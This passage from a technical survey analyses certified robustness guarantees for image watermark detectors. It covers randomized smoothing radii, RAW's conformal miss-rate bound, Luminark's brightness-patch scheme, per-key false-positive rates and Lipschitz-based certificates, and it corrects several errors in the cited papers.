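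An attacker who saves the result as an 8-bit file can change each value only by whole steps. Within a radius of 0.32, the attacker could change about 6,650 of the 49,152 values (14%) by one step each, or a single value by 81 steps. Changing every value by one step gives a length of 0.87, well outside the certified set. Rounding a picture with continuous values to 8 bits typically makes a change of length about 0.25. The largest changes this certificate can cover are therefore only slightly larger than rounding error, and no viewer would notice them if they were spread evenly over the picture.

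The radius is also small compared with the limit imposed by the watermark itself. For a mark at 40 dB, that limit is about seven times the sampling ceiling at σ = 0.1. Much of this gap comes from the chosen noise level and sample size, so a better decoder could in principle close some of it.

A 512 × 512 image has 16 times as many entries, so a radius of 0.32 amounts to only 0.09 of a step per value, or about 69 dB. Giving the same protection per pixel would take a radius four times as long, so σ would have to rise from 0.1 to 0.4. Cohen and colleagues argue that high-resolution images can tolerate stronger noise, because averaging neighbouring pixels removes much of the noise and leaves the objects recognisable. Averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, for example, divides the standard deviation of the noise by four. This works for a watermark only if the mark also survives the averaging, as one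 made of coarse patterns would. A mark that relies on differences between neighbouring pixels would disappear with the noise.

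## Guarantees on error rates across many images

The smoothed decoders of Jiang and colleagues need a separate proof for each image. A provider may care more about error rates across many images, such as the share of its own outputs that the detector will miss or the number of ordinary photographs it will flag. Two image watermarks offer such guarantees. RAW limits the share of watermarked images that the detector misses, even after a very small attack, and Luminark limits the chance of flagging an unmarked image. RAW's limit is an average over images, so it can fail for a particular group of images, and Luminark's is an average over secret keys, so it can fail for a particular key.

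### RAW: a learned pattern and a smoothed score

Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *RAW*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, do without a bit string. Their watermark is a pair of patterns, v and u, each the size of the image, and they add the same pair to every picture x:

marked image = F⁻¹(F(x) + c₁v) + c₂u.

F is the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. The pattern v changes the waves, and the pattern u changes the pixels directly. Xian and colleagues chose v because patterns among the waves tend to survive shifting and resizing, and added u because it survives noise better. The constants c₁ and c₂ set how visible the mark is.

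A classifier, the standard image-recognition network ResNet 18, gives each picture a score V between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to carry the mark. Training alternates between teaching the network to separate marked from unmarked images, including edited copies, and adjusting the patterns to make them easier to separate. It used 500 images per dataset. After training, marking a picture takes about 0.005 seconds, compared with over a second for RivaGAN, which runs an encoder network. RAW's marked images have a PSNR of about 29 dB, compared with 36 to 39 dB for RivaGAN, so RAW's mark alters the image considerably more.

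The detector smooths V with Gaussian noise ε of standard deviation σ and rescales the result:

S(x) = Φ⁻¹(average of V(x + ε)).

The argument about overlapping noise clouds also works for scores between 0 and 1, so a change of ℓ2 length γ can move S by at most γ/σ. This means S has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. An image counts as watermarked if S(x) is at least τ.

### Setting the threshold by conformal prediction

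Conformal prediction sets a cutoff from held-out examples without assuming any formula for how their scores are distributed. It does assume that the new example and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. The score of a new marked image is then equally likely to have any of the n + 1 possible ranks among the scores of n held-out marked images. If the cutoff is the k-th lowest held-out score, the new score falls below it, and the detector misses the image, with probability k/(n + 1). With 999 held-out images and the tenth lowest score as the cutoff, that probability is 1%.

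Xian and colleagues use "watermarked" as their null hypothesis, the assumption that stands unless the evidence is against it. A "false positive" in their paper is therefore a watermarked image that the detector misses, and their "false positive rate" is what most papers call the false negative rate. Their theorem does not limit false alarms, in which the detector flags an unmarked image, so a detector that labeled every image as watermarked would satisfy it.

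The 1% in the example is an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set can produce a worse cutoff. RAW's theorem guarantees that the miss rate is at most a chosen target r, except with a small probability β that the calibration set is unlucky. The proof below uses G(s) for the true share of marked images that score at or below s, and Ĝ(s) for the share in the calibration set.

1. An attack of length at most γ lowers S by at most γ/σ.
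2. The attacked image can therefore fall below τ only if the original scored below τ + γ/σ.
3. With probability at least 1 − β, G and Ĝ differ by at most e = √(ln(2/β) / 2n) at every score. This is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality.
4. If τ satisfies Ĝ(τ + γ/σ) = r − e, the share of images that an attack can hide is at most (r − e) + e = r.

The provider finds a score q such that a fraction r − e of its calibration images score below it, then sets the threshold τ = q − γ/σ. Subtracting γ/σ lowers the threshold so that the detector still catches marked images whose watermark an attack has weakened.

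The preprint of *RAW* (Xian, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2024) has τ − γ/σ in this equation, which would raise the threshold to q + γ/σ. An attack could then hide images with original scores as high as q + 2γ/σ, and the theorem would not follow. The NeurIPS version has τ + γ/σ in both the main text and the proof, which agrees with the derivation above. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) describes the same margin in an earlier method for classifiers. That method raises the threshold because its high scores mean a poor fit.

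### What the experiments certify

Xian and colleagues set σ = 0.05 and γ = 0.001 and averaged the miss rate over five runs. The table gives their targets and results, and the number of calibration images needed for a valid threshold at β = 0.05. The theorem requires e to be smaller than r, which determines the third column. The last column is for a simpler rule that sets q to the lowest calibration score. The probability that more than a share r of the population lies below that score is (1 − r)ⁿ, so n only has to be large enough to make this smaller than β.

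| Target miss rate | Observed | Images needed, RAW's formula | Images needed, lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0042 | about 73,800 | 598 |
| 0.01 | 0.0089 | about 18,400 | 299 |
| 0.05 | 0.043 | 738 | 59 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 185 | 29 |

RAW's formula needs so many images because it controls the whole curve G at once, although the threshold depends on a single point.

Neither version of the paper gives the size of the calibration set, and the observed rates are closer to the targets than the formula implies. With 1,000 calibration images, e is 0.043, so a target of 0.1 should produce a miss rate of about 0.057, but the observed rate was 0.095. The experiments probably used far more images or left out the correction. For calibration sets that are too small, Xian and colleagues set τ to the maximum calibration score and say that no guarantee applies. That threshold would miss nearly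 every marked image, so they presumably meant the minimum.

For ordinary 8-bit image files, the guarantee covers only the unaltered picture, because even the smallest possible change exceeds the certified radius γ of 0.001. With pixel values from 0 to 1, changing one colour channel of one pixel by a single level moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 1/255, or about 0.0039. Saving a freshly marked 512 × 512 picture as an 8-bit file moves it by about 1.0, a thousand times the radius, so the calibration scores should come from saved files.

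At these settings the margin γ/σ is 0.02, which near S = 0 corresponds to a drop in the average noisy score from 0.500 to 0.492. The observed rates therefore show that calibration works on similar images, but they barely test the part of the theorem about attacks, and they would have been much the same with the preprint's wrong sign.

The method could certify a larger γ if nearly all marked images had average noisy scores of at least 0.99 and nearly all unmarked ones scored at most 0.01. Their values of S would then be 4.65 apart, which would allow γ of up to 0.23 at σ = 0.05. This is of the same order as the radii that Jiang and colleagues certified. A larger σ might raise this limit, since Xian and colleagues trained their classifier with noise of standard deviation 0.5.

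Any such extension would also have to allow for sampling error, because the proof treats the average of V over the noise as exact. Yan and colleagues showed that omitting this allowance invalidated the earlier classifier method's guarantee, and the same objection applies to RAW. Their repair uses the sampled average as the score and adds an error allowance for both the original and the attacked image. With 10,000 noisy copies and a failure probability of 0.001, each allowance is 0.019. Together, the two allowances are more than four times the 0.008 by which the attack that RAW certifies against can move the average score at most. Reducing their total to 0.008 would take about 216,000 copies per picture.

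*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that in classification, this correction often leads to prediction sets that contain every label. For a watermark, the equivalent would be a threshold so low that the detector flags every image. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) avoids sampling by using networks whose Lipschitz constant is limited by design.

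Evidence about larger edits to RAW images comes from tests. Xian and colleagues report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random marked image scores higher than a random unmarked one. On two sets of AI-generated images, it was 0.98 without edits and averaged 0.92 and 0.90 over nine edits and attacks. It was 0.96 and 0.84 after a 90-degree rotation, and 0.83 and 0.82 after an attack that regenerates the picture with a diffusion model. The scores therefore still help distinguish marked from unmarked images after an edit, but the AUROC doesn't give the miss rate at the certified threshold. If an edit lowered every score by the same amount, the AUROC would not change, but the detector could miss every marked image.

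### A low average can hide weak images

RAW's guarantee limits the miss rate for an image drawn at random from the provider's output, but the rate for particular kinds of image can be much higher. Suppose 95% of a provider's images look like photographs and 5% are flat line drawings, and the detector misses 0.2% of the photograph-like images and 16.2% of the drawings. The overall miss rate is 0.19% + 0.81% = 1%, which meets a target of 1%, but someone who generates only line drawings has about a one in six chance of evading detection with each image.

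An attacker can also choose among images. At a miss rate of 1%, anyone who generates 100 pictures has a 63% chance of getting at least one that the detector misses without any editing. An attacker who can query the detector can find that picture and publish it. A certificate for a single image prevents this, because the provider can check each picture before release and reject or re-mark any with a weak watermark.

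RAW's smoothed score could support that check too. If S(x) is above τ, no change shorter than σ · (S(x) − τ) can hide the mark in x. This certified radius for a single image requires no assumption about how x relates to other images. Conformal prediction adds a statement about how often future images will have a radius of at least γ, and only that statement depends on exchangeability.

### Luminark: a secret pattern of bright and dark patches

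Luminark, by Xu and colleagues, divides the image into 64 square patches and draws a secret brightness cutoff between 0.4 and 0.6 and a secret plus or minus sign for each patch. Brightness is a weighted average of the patch's red, green and blue values, with weights of 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114. A patch with a plus sign matches if its brightness is at or above its cutoff, and a patch with a minus sign matches if its brightness is below. The detector flags the image if enough patches match.

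Luminark adds the pattern while the picture is being generated. Image generators work in steps, and a common technique called guidance nudges the unfinished picture towards a goal at each step. Luminark's guidance adds up how far each unmatched patch is from its cutoff and adjusts the picture to reduce this total. The method doesn't require retraining the generator, and it works on both diffusion models and autoregressive ones, which build a picture piece by piece. To match the pattern, the generator sometimes changes the brightness slightly and sometimes adds an object to the scene. If the finished picture has too few matches, the provider generates another. In one set of experiments, this took about 2.3 attempts per image.

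The false-alarm bound is a probability over the random draw of the secret, with the image held fixed. It covers any image made without knowledge of the secret. Each patch of such an image is either above or below its cutoff, and the secret's sign for that patch is an independent fair coin toss, so the number of matches follows a binomial distribution whatever the image shows.

Xu and colleagues give match-rate thresholds of 0.61 and 0.625 for a false positive rate of 1%, but these thresholds do not achieve that rate. With 64 patches, both require at least 40 matches, which gives a false positive rate of 3.0% under the binomial formula. A rate below 1% requires at least 42 matches, which gives 0.84%.

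The bound doesn't cover missed watermarks or forgers who learn the pattern. An attacker could probably work out many of the signs by comparing the average brightness of each patch in many marked pictures with that in ordinary ones. Xu and colleagues also prove nothing about edits, although a worst-case bound is possible for small pixel changes because they shift the patch averages predictably.

They tested edits instead. For each of nine generators, they drew 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked images and applied nine transformations, repeating everything 20 times with different random seeds. The accuracy, meaning the share of all images that the detector classified correctly, was between 94.5% and 99.5%. Some of the results were:

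| Edit | Setting | Accuracy across the nine generators |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | quality 50 | 98.6–99.5% |
| Cropping | 2-pixel border, then resized | 95.1–96.8% |
| Colour change | hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, each by up to 10% | 94.5–96.0% |

The other edits were rescaling, median filtering, blurring, reduction to 64 colours, added noise and sharpening. Most of them leave patch averages nearly unchanged, so a pattern made of those averages should survive them. The crop was also very mild. Removing two pixels from each side of a 512 × 512 picture barely moves the 64-pixel patches, whereas removing a quarter of the width would put many of them over different content. Mirroring the picture also moves the patches. Xu and colleagues suggest running the detector on both the picture and its mirror image and flagging the picture if either tests positive, but this can nearly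 double the false positive rate.

The accuracies also seem too high for the printed thresholds. If the detector flagged 3% of unmarked images, its accuracy could not exceed 98.5%. The experiments may have used a stricter threshold, or the 20 random patterns may have happened to produce fewer false positives than expected.

### One key for every image

Luminark's bound averages over all the keys a provider might have drawn, but the provider draws one and keeps it. For example, every patch of a scanned page of text on white paper is bright, so the page matches the key wherever the key has a plus sign. At the 40-match threshold, the detector flags every such page if the key has 40 or more plus signs, as 3.0% of keys do, and flags none otherwise. The average rate over all keys is therefore 3.0%, exactly as the formula gives, but any one provider's rate on these pages is either 0% or 100%.

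Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, measured how often this happens with three other image watermarks. They drew 1,000 keys for each and ran the detectors, set to a nominal false positive rate of 1%, on seven collections of unmarked images. For Stable Signature, the false positive rate averaged over all keys never exceeded 0.70%, but 8% to 12% of keys in each collection had a rate above 1.5%. This is because the decoder's biases cancel out only in the average over keys.

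Dao and colleagues also tested a fix based on Markov's inequality. If the false positive rate averaged over keys is at most r²/4, then at most a share r/2 of the keys can have a rate above r/2. The combined chance of drawing such a key, or of flagging an unmarked image with any other key, is then at most r. For r = 1%, the detector's nominal false positive rate must be 0.0025%. With this cutoff, none of the 1,000 keys for any of the three watermarks exceeded 1.5% on any collection. The detectors still found at least 99.9% of marked images, in tests that included JPEG compression at quality 50. They did not test Luminark, but with 64 patches the same rule would require 49 matches instead of 42. The watermark would then tolerate less editing unless the generator also embedded the pattern more strongly.

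This fix needs no calibration images, so it remains valid even if the kind of unmarked images changes. There is still a small chance of drawing a bad key.

### When new images differ from the calibration set

A provider could instead measure its own key's false positive rate on real images and set the threshold by conformal prediction. Dao and colleagues also tried this, using 10,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, to set each key's threshold for a 1% false positive rate. They then tested the detectors on other images. The table shows the share of keys whose false positive rate was above 1.5%. It covers Stable Signature; Tree-Ring, which places a pattern in a diffusion model's starting noise; and VideoSeal, a post-hoc mark with 256 bits.

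| Unmarked test images | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | VideoSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other COCO photographs | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unmarked AI-generated images | 0.3% | 15.1% | 0.4% |
| Textures | 5.2% | 26.4% | 0.6% |
| Screenshots of web pages | 30.4% | 16.4% | 3.2% |
| Chest X-rays | 40.1% | 10.6% | 11.7% |

Calibration worked almost perfectly on images of the same kind as those used to calibrate, but often failed on others. For Tree-Ring on X-rays, it made error rates worse. Under the theoretical cutoff, only 4.3% of keys had an error rate above 1.5%. Calibration loosened that cutoff because it was stricter than necessary on COCO photographs, but the stricter cutoff was necessary on X-rays. Whitening, which removes a decoder's average bias, has the same weakness because it also relies on a sample of images.

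Time alone can cause a shift. When Dao and colleagues calibrated on photographs uploaded to Wikimedia Commons in one year and tested on photographs from later years, the share of bad keys for Stable Signature grew with the number of years between them. The shares for Tree-Ring and VideoSeal stayed close to the level expected from chance.

A detector can miss its target false positive rate even when the images have not changed. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) set each threshold at the 99th percentile of scores from 100 unmarked images. On 500 new images, it reports false positive rates of 1.7% for Tree-Ring and up to 3.4% for other marks. With 100 scores, the 99th percentile is just above the second highest, and a new exchangeable image exceeds that threshold with probability 2/101, or about 2%. The rate also varies a good deal from one set of 100 images to another, so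 chance could explain all of these results. The conformal rule would have used the highest score as the threshold, with an expected rate just under 1%.

RAW calibrates on marked images, so the relevant population is the provider's own output. A new version of the generator may produce images with different textures or colours, which may shift the classifier's scores. The mix of requests can also change while the generator, watermark and detector stay the same. In the example with line drawings, the miss rate would rise from 1% to 8.2% if drawings grew from 5% to half of all requests. In general, if a share w of new images comes from a source that the calibration set did not represent, the theorem still limits the miss rate for the rest to r, but the overall rate could be as high as (1 − w) · r + w.

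There is little direct evidence on how RAW's scores shift on new material. Xian and colleagues trained a watermark and classifier on one set of AI-generated images, then applied them to short videos made from another set and reached an AUROC of 0.96. This suggests that the classifier can recognise the mark on new material, but a threshold set on the original images might no longer give the target miss rate.

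*Watermarking* (2026), which deals mainly with text, proposes a stricter procedure. It calibrates marked and unmarked items separately within declared categories, each defined by properties such as language, subject area and generator setting. The detector can't change once calibration has begun. The category must be chosen before anyone sees the test score, because choosing a favourable one afterwards invalidates the guarantee. Each category needs its own calibration set, with at least 99 examples for a 1% error rate. For images, the categories might be defined by generator version, resolution and style.

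Recalibrating the threshold is practical for marked images, because a provider can generate as many as it likes. After each update, about 600 new pictures from current prompts would be enough to reset RAW's threshold for a miss rate of 0.5% by the lowest-score rule. Unmarked images are harder to sample, since they include every photograph, scan and drawing that anyone might submit, and people are more likely to submit pictures they already suspect. A bound over random keys with the stricter cutoff is therefore safer than calibration for limiting false alarms.

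## Other norms, and certificates that need no sampling

Randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise gives a certified radius R in ℓ2 norm. An attacker may instead be limited in how much any single pixel value can change (ℓ∞) or in the total change across all pixel values (ℓ1). An ℓ2 certificate also implies a certificate in each of these norms, but the ℓ∞ radius is very small. For some simple detectors, the distance to the decision boundary can be calculated directly, and the resulting radius can be much larger than any that smoothing has certified.

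### Converting an ℓ2 radius

For any change δ to an image with d pixel values,

‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

The left inequality holds because squaring the sum of the absolute entries gives the sum of the squares plus cross terms that are never negative. The right one holds because each of the d entries has a square of at most ‖δ‖∞². An ℓ2 radius of R therefore guarantees an ℓ1 radius of R and an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. The factor √d comes from the worst case for ℓ∞, where every value changes by ε and the change has a Euclidean length of ε√d.

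A 128 × 128 colour image has d = 49,152, so √d is about 222. Dividing the sampling ceiling of 0.32 for σ = 0.1 by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0014, less than half a step in an 8-bit file. Any edit to such a file changes at least one value by at least a whole step, so the ℓ∞ certificate covers no edited file. The ℓ1 certificate covers one-step changes to as many as 81 values.

For ℓ1, converting the ℓ2 guarantee already gives the largest radius that Gaussian smoothing can certify. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) derived, for many kinds of noise, the largest ℓ1 radius that can be guaranteed when a share p of noisy copies is classified correctly. For Gaussian noise it is σ · Φ⁻¹(p), the same as the ℓ2 radius. For uniform noise, drawn evenly between −λ and λ, it is λ(2p − 1). At equal standard deviations, uniform noise gives 1.04σ against 0.84σ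 for Gaussian noise when p is 80%, but 1.70σ against 2.33σ when p is 99%. A watermark decoder that is nearly always right under noise may therefore do better with Gaussian noise. In their image-classification tests, uniform noise gave the best ℓ1 results. At an ℓ1 radius of 1, they certified 49% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, compared with 40% for the previous best method.

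### Why a different noise does not rescue ℓ∞

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would give equally natural guarantees for other norms. Three papers from 2020 showed that high dimension limits such guarantees for ℓp norms with p above 2, including ℓ∞.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered noise that is independent from one pixel value to the next. Their proof uses a classifier that adds up all the noisy values and compares the total with a cutoff. The noise in the total has a standard deviation of σ√d, while an attacker who raises every value by ε shifts the total by εd. The shift is therefore ε√d/σ standard deviations. A sum of so many independent terms is close to normal whatever the shape of the noise, so the decision flips at about

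ε = σ · Φ⁻¹(p) / √d,

which is the radius that Gaussian smoothing already gives by conversion. The formal bounds leave some room for improvement. For a family of distributions that includes Laplace and uniform noise, they allow a radius about 3.4 times the Gaussian one at p = 99.9%, but the normal approximation suggests that the real gain is much smaller. A better-shaped noise might still have helped by making the classifier more accurate. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs, Kumar and colleagues found that accuracy depended on the noise's standard deviation and hardly at all on its shape.

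Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allowed any noise distribution, including noise correlated between pixels. They proved that for a guarantee to hold for every base classifier, the noise variance must grow at least in proportion to d^(1−2/p) for 99% of the pixel values, which for ℓ∞ means at least in proportion to d. They conclude that dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d is almost the best that smoothing can do for ℓ∞.

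Researchers often test image classifiers against changes of up to 8 grey levels per value. At 128 × 128, certifying that ℓ∞ radius by conversion takes an ℓ2 radius of 7.0. With 10,000 noisy copies, this requires noise with σ of at least 2.2, more than twice the range from black to white. Certifying a single grey level requires σ of at least 0.27, which a decoder trained for strong noise might tolerate.

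Yang and colleagues let the noise depend on the image, which Kumar and colleagues had recommended exploring. Their theorem covers any smoothing scheme that uses only the probabilities of the answers under noise. To rule out useless schemes, it requires that for any two images at least a distance of 1 apart, some classifier can still tell them apart after smoothing. Under this condition, the certified ℓ∞ radius cannot shrink more slowly than 1/√d, and the ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii cannot grow with d.

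### What the theorems leave possible

Collecting more information than a single probability can overcome the barrier. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, measure how often the base classifier is right under two noise distributions, which rules out many of the worst-case classifiers that limit ordinary smoothing. They prove an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d if the classifier makes no errors when the noise is short, for example on the shorter half of all Gaussian noise patterns. The proof also requires large enough images and smoothing noise whose length varies widely from copy to copy. The bound is 4.4σ for a 128 × 128 image and 17.7σ for a 512 × 512 one, if the theorem applies at these sizes. The corresponding ℓ∞ radius stays at 0.02σ, which is only half a grey level for σ = 0.1.

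A finite sample cannot prove that a classifier makes no errors, so practical radii are smaller. With 100,000 noisy copies, Li and colleagues certified larger radii than existing methods on three standard image-classification datasets, but they did not test watermark decoders.

Another approach is to reduce the number of dimensions. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) removes features that matter little statistically but that attackers can exploit, and smooths in the smaller space that remains. This could remove an invisible watermark, which may lie in those features. A designer would have to choose which directions to keep so that the mark survives.

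The usefulness condition in the theorem of Yang and colleagues, which they call very mild, is stronger than a watermark needs. On a scale from 0 to 1, two images are an ℓ∞ distance of 1 apart if a single value is 0 in one and 1 in the other. Smoothing must therefore preserve the difference between two images that differ in only one value. A watermark spread over thousands of values can survive noise that hides every such difference, so σ could grow with the size of the image.

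### Whether higher resolution helps

Kumar and colleagues worked out that if σ can grow in proportion to √d with no loss of accuracy, as the averaging argument of Cohen and colleagues suggests, then the ℓ2 radius also grows as √d and the ℓ∞ radius stays constant.

To test the idea, they first trained separate classifiers on CIFAR-10 at 8 × 8, 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 pixels, with the noise fixed at σ = 0.12. Accuracy under noise rose with resolution, by enough to offset the loss from the higher dimension. Then they compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet, whose images have 49 times as many values. The ℓ2 radius did not rise substantially, so the ℓ∞ radius fell by almost the full factor of 7. They attribute this to people using high-resolution datasets for tasks that need the extra detail, which leaves less redundancy.

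A watermark provider can choose which of these cases applies. If a 30-bit message stays at 30 bits when the image grows from 128 × 128 to 512 × 512, 16 times as many values carry each bit. With the same mark strength per value, the decoder can in principle tolerate four times the noise, which multiplies the ℓ2 radius by four and leaves the ℓ∞ radius unchanged. The provider loses this benefit if it uses the extra room for a longer message.

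Higher resolution cannot raise the ℓ∞ radius beyond the strength of the mark. If the encoder changes no pixel value by more than 0.01 (2.6 grey levels), changes of at most 0.01 can undo the mark at any resolution. A certificate against changes of 8 grey levels would therefore require a much stronger mark.

### The exact distance for a linear detector

Many early watermarks used a linear correlation detector. It multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a secret weight wᵢ, adds up the products to get a score s(x), and declares the image watermarked if s(x) is at least τ. Write m for the margin s(x) − τ. A change δ moves the score by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ, and the largest such movement for a given size of δ is known exactly in each norm. Dividing the margin by it gives the distance to the decision boundary:

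| Norm | Distance to the boundary | Shortest change that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | m / ‖w‖₂ | Change each value in proportion to its weight |
| ℓ∞ | m / ‖w‖₁ | Move every value by the same amount, against the sign of its weight |
| ℓ1 | m / ‖w‖∞ | Put the whole change on the value with the largest weight |

These distances are exact as long as the attacked values stay between 0 and 1. If the attack would push values outside that range, the attacker needs a larger change.

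Suppose each weight is +1 or −1 and the encoder adds 0.01 times the weight to each value, which gives a PSNR of 40 dB. For a 128 × 128 colour image, the embedded pattern has an ℓ2 length of 2.22. If τ lies halfway between the scores of the marked and unmarked images, each image is 1.11 from the boundary in ℓ2 and 0.005 in ℓ∞, or 1.3 grey levels. No detector can increase both ℓ2 distances, because it gives different answers in the two certified regions, so they cannot overlap and their radii can add up to at most 2.22.

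In practice, the picture's content also correlates slightly with the weights. If the pattern is random and the pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, this typically moves the ℓ2 distance by about 0.25 in either direction. At 512 × 512, the average distance rises to 4.4 while the variation stays the same, so the larger image is more robust and more predictable.

Smoothing would in principle give the same answer, because the standard smoothing certificate is exact for linear classifiers, as Li and colleagues note. A noisy copy stays above τ with probability p = Φ(m / (σ‖w‖₂)), and substituting this into R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p) gives m / ‖w‖₂. But with σ = 0.1 and a distance of 1.11, p is Φ(11.1), which is too close to 1 to distinguish by sampling. Smoothing with 10,000 copies would certify 0.32, less than a third of the true distance, while the direct calculation takes one pass over the image.

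However, a linear detector works only when the picture lines up with the weights. For a random pattern like this one, shifting the picture by one pixel destroys the correlation. Designers train neural decoders on cropped, resized and rotated images to avoid this problem, but these networks are not linear.

### Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant

A neural decoder can still have a certificate of the same form if its Lipschitz constant L is known. If a change of ℓ2 length r moves the score by at most Lr, the decision cannot flip while r is below

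margin / L.

For a linear detector, L is ‖w‖₂ and this bound equals the true distance. For other detectors, the bound may be much smaller than the true distance. RAW's smoothed score has a known L, but estimating the score requires sampling. A network built to have a small L would need only one run.

*Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* describes the usual design for decoders that output bits. A network turns the image into a list of numbers z, called the latent vector, and a final linear layer computes Wz + b and reads each bit from the sign of one entry. The smallest change to z that flips bit i has length exactly |wᵢ·z + bᵢ| / ‖wᵢ‖₂, where wᵢ is the i-th row of W. Dividing this length by the network's Lipschitz constant L gives a lower bound on the change to the image needed to flip the bit.

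Suppose all 30 bits are right and detection requires 25. An attacker must flip six bits, so the length of the change must be at least the sixth-smallest bit distance divided by L. If the rows of W are at right angles, the six latent movements combine by Pythagoras' theorem. If every bit distance is g, this raises the bound from g/L to √6 · g/L, about 2.4 g/L. Regression smoothing has the same kind of advantage over a bit-by-bit vote.

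No one can compute the exact global constant of a large network in practice, so the paper estimates local ones. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, it measures how much the network magnifies the most damaging tiny change, and then averages the results:

| Watermark | Part of the decoder tested | Estimated constant |
|---|---|---|
| PixelSeal | neural network | 1,079 |
| VideoSeal | neural network | 595 |
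| TrustMark | neural network | 120 |
| Broken Arrows (2008) | wavelet transform | 1, by design |

The wavelet transform in Broken Arrows preserves Euclidean distances, so its constant does not need to be estimated. The three neural figures are not certificates, because a slope measured at one image describes only very small changes, and the network may be steeper a short distance away. A certificate of radius R requires an upper bound on the slope everywhere within R of the image being certified, which an average over 100 images does not provide.

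The constants also do not rank the watermarks by robustness. Multiplying every latent number by ten would multiply both L and the margins by ten without changing how easily an attacker could remove the mark. Even if the averages were valid bounds, a radius of 0.32 would require a latent margin of 345 for PixelSeal and 38 for TrustMark, and the paper does not tabulate the margins. The paper argues that large constants let small changes remove these watermarks. This is plausible, but the margins or direct attacks are needed to support it.

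The paper's own watermark, Secure Neural Watermarking (SNW), addresses a different problem, the recovery of a secret key from marked images. SNW uses PixelSeal's network without the final linear layer and reads the message with the key, a set of mutually perpendicular directions in a 768-dimensional latent space. At a PSNR of 48 dB, it carries about 2.5 times as much information as PixelSeal. Under a statistical model of the latent vectors, the paper proves that an attacker cannot recover the key from marked images by principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions of variation in data. The paper excludes attacks on individual pixels and gives no Lipschitz estimate for SNW. The perpendicular directions would suit the stronger Pythagorean bound, but applying it would first require a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

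Limiting L also limits the margin, so it does not by itself produce a large radius. If the encoder adds a mark of length 2.22, the output of a decoder with L = 1 can change by at most 2.22. The radii for the marked and unmarked pictures can therefore add up to at most 2.22, so the best possible result is the same as for the linear detector.

### A worked bound for brightness patterns

Luminark's detector compares 64 patch averages with secret cutoffs, so it needs no Lipschitz estimate. The detection rule of Xu and colleagues gives an exact bound for pixel changes.

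The brightness weights for red, green and blue add up to 1, so an ℓ∞ change of ε moves the brightness by at most ε. For ℓ2, treat the brightness of a patch of k × k pixels as a linear detector. Its weights have a Euclidean length of

√(0.299² + 0.587² + 0.114²) / k ≈ 0.669 / k.

Moving the brightness by g therefore takes an ℓ2 change of at least gk/0.669. For a 16 × 16 patch and g = 0.05, this is about 1.2.

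Changing one patch rarely defeats the detector. If 61 of the 64 patches match and detection requires 42, an attacker has to flip 20 of them. The patches do not overlap, so the squares of their separate ℓ2 changes add up. If each patch clears its cutoff by 0.05, flipping twenty takes √20 times as much as flipping one:

| Image | Patch | ℓ2 change to move one patch by 0.05 | ℓ2 change to move twenty | ℓ∞ change |
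|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 16 × 16 | 1.2 | 5.4 | 0.05 |
| 256 × 256 | 32 × 32 | 2.4 | 10.7 | 0.05 |
| 512 × 512 | 64 × 64 | 4.8 | 21.4 | 0.05 |

Xu and colleagues used images of the two larger sizes. In the 128 × 128 row, which can be compared with smoothing, the radius of 5.4 is about 17 times the sampling ceiling of 0.32. In ℓ∞, the certificate covers changes of almost 13 grey levels to every value at once, at any resolution. Luminark can exceed the limits for a faint added mark because the generator adapts the picture itself to the pattern, so the marked picture may be very far from the one the generator would otherwise have produced.

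In general, if an attacker has to flip j patches, the ℓ2 radius is k/0.669 times the square root of the sum of the j smallest squared margins among the matching patches. The ℓ∞ radius is the j-th smallest margin. Both radii hold even if the attacker knows the secret pattern. The same calculation with the unmatched patches gives a radius against forgery.

But real margins may be much smaller than 0.05. Luminark's guidance penalizes a patch only until it crosses its cutoff, and the generator accepts the first picture with enough matches. A picture with exactly the required 42 matches fails when one patch flips. If its 42 margins were drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 0.1, the smallest would average about 0.0023. The ℓ2 radius would then be 0.06 with 16 × 16 patches and 0.22 with 64 × 64 patches.

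One robustness test is weak evidence that some margins are this small. For the largest diffusion model, detection accuracy was 99.2% after JPEG compression but 95.9% after Xu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 25 grey levels. This noise typically changes the average brightness of a 64 × 64 patch by only about a quarter of a grey level. However, pixel values near black or white cannot move freely in both directions, which may shift the averages further, so the lower accuracy does not prove that the margins are this small.

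A provider could fix this by changing the penalty so that guidance continues until each patch clears its cutoff by a chosen margin. It could also check every picture's radius before release, since the calculation needs only the 64 patch averages. Larger margins would restrict the generator more, probably requiring more attempts per picture or lowering image quality.

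## Certifying against rotation, scaling and shifting

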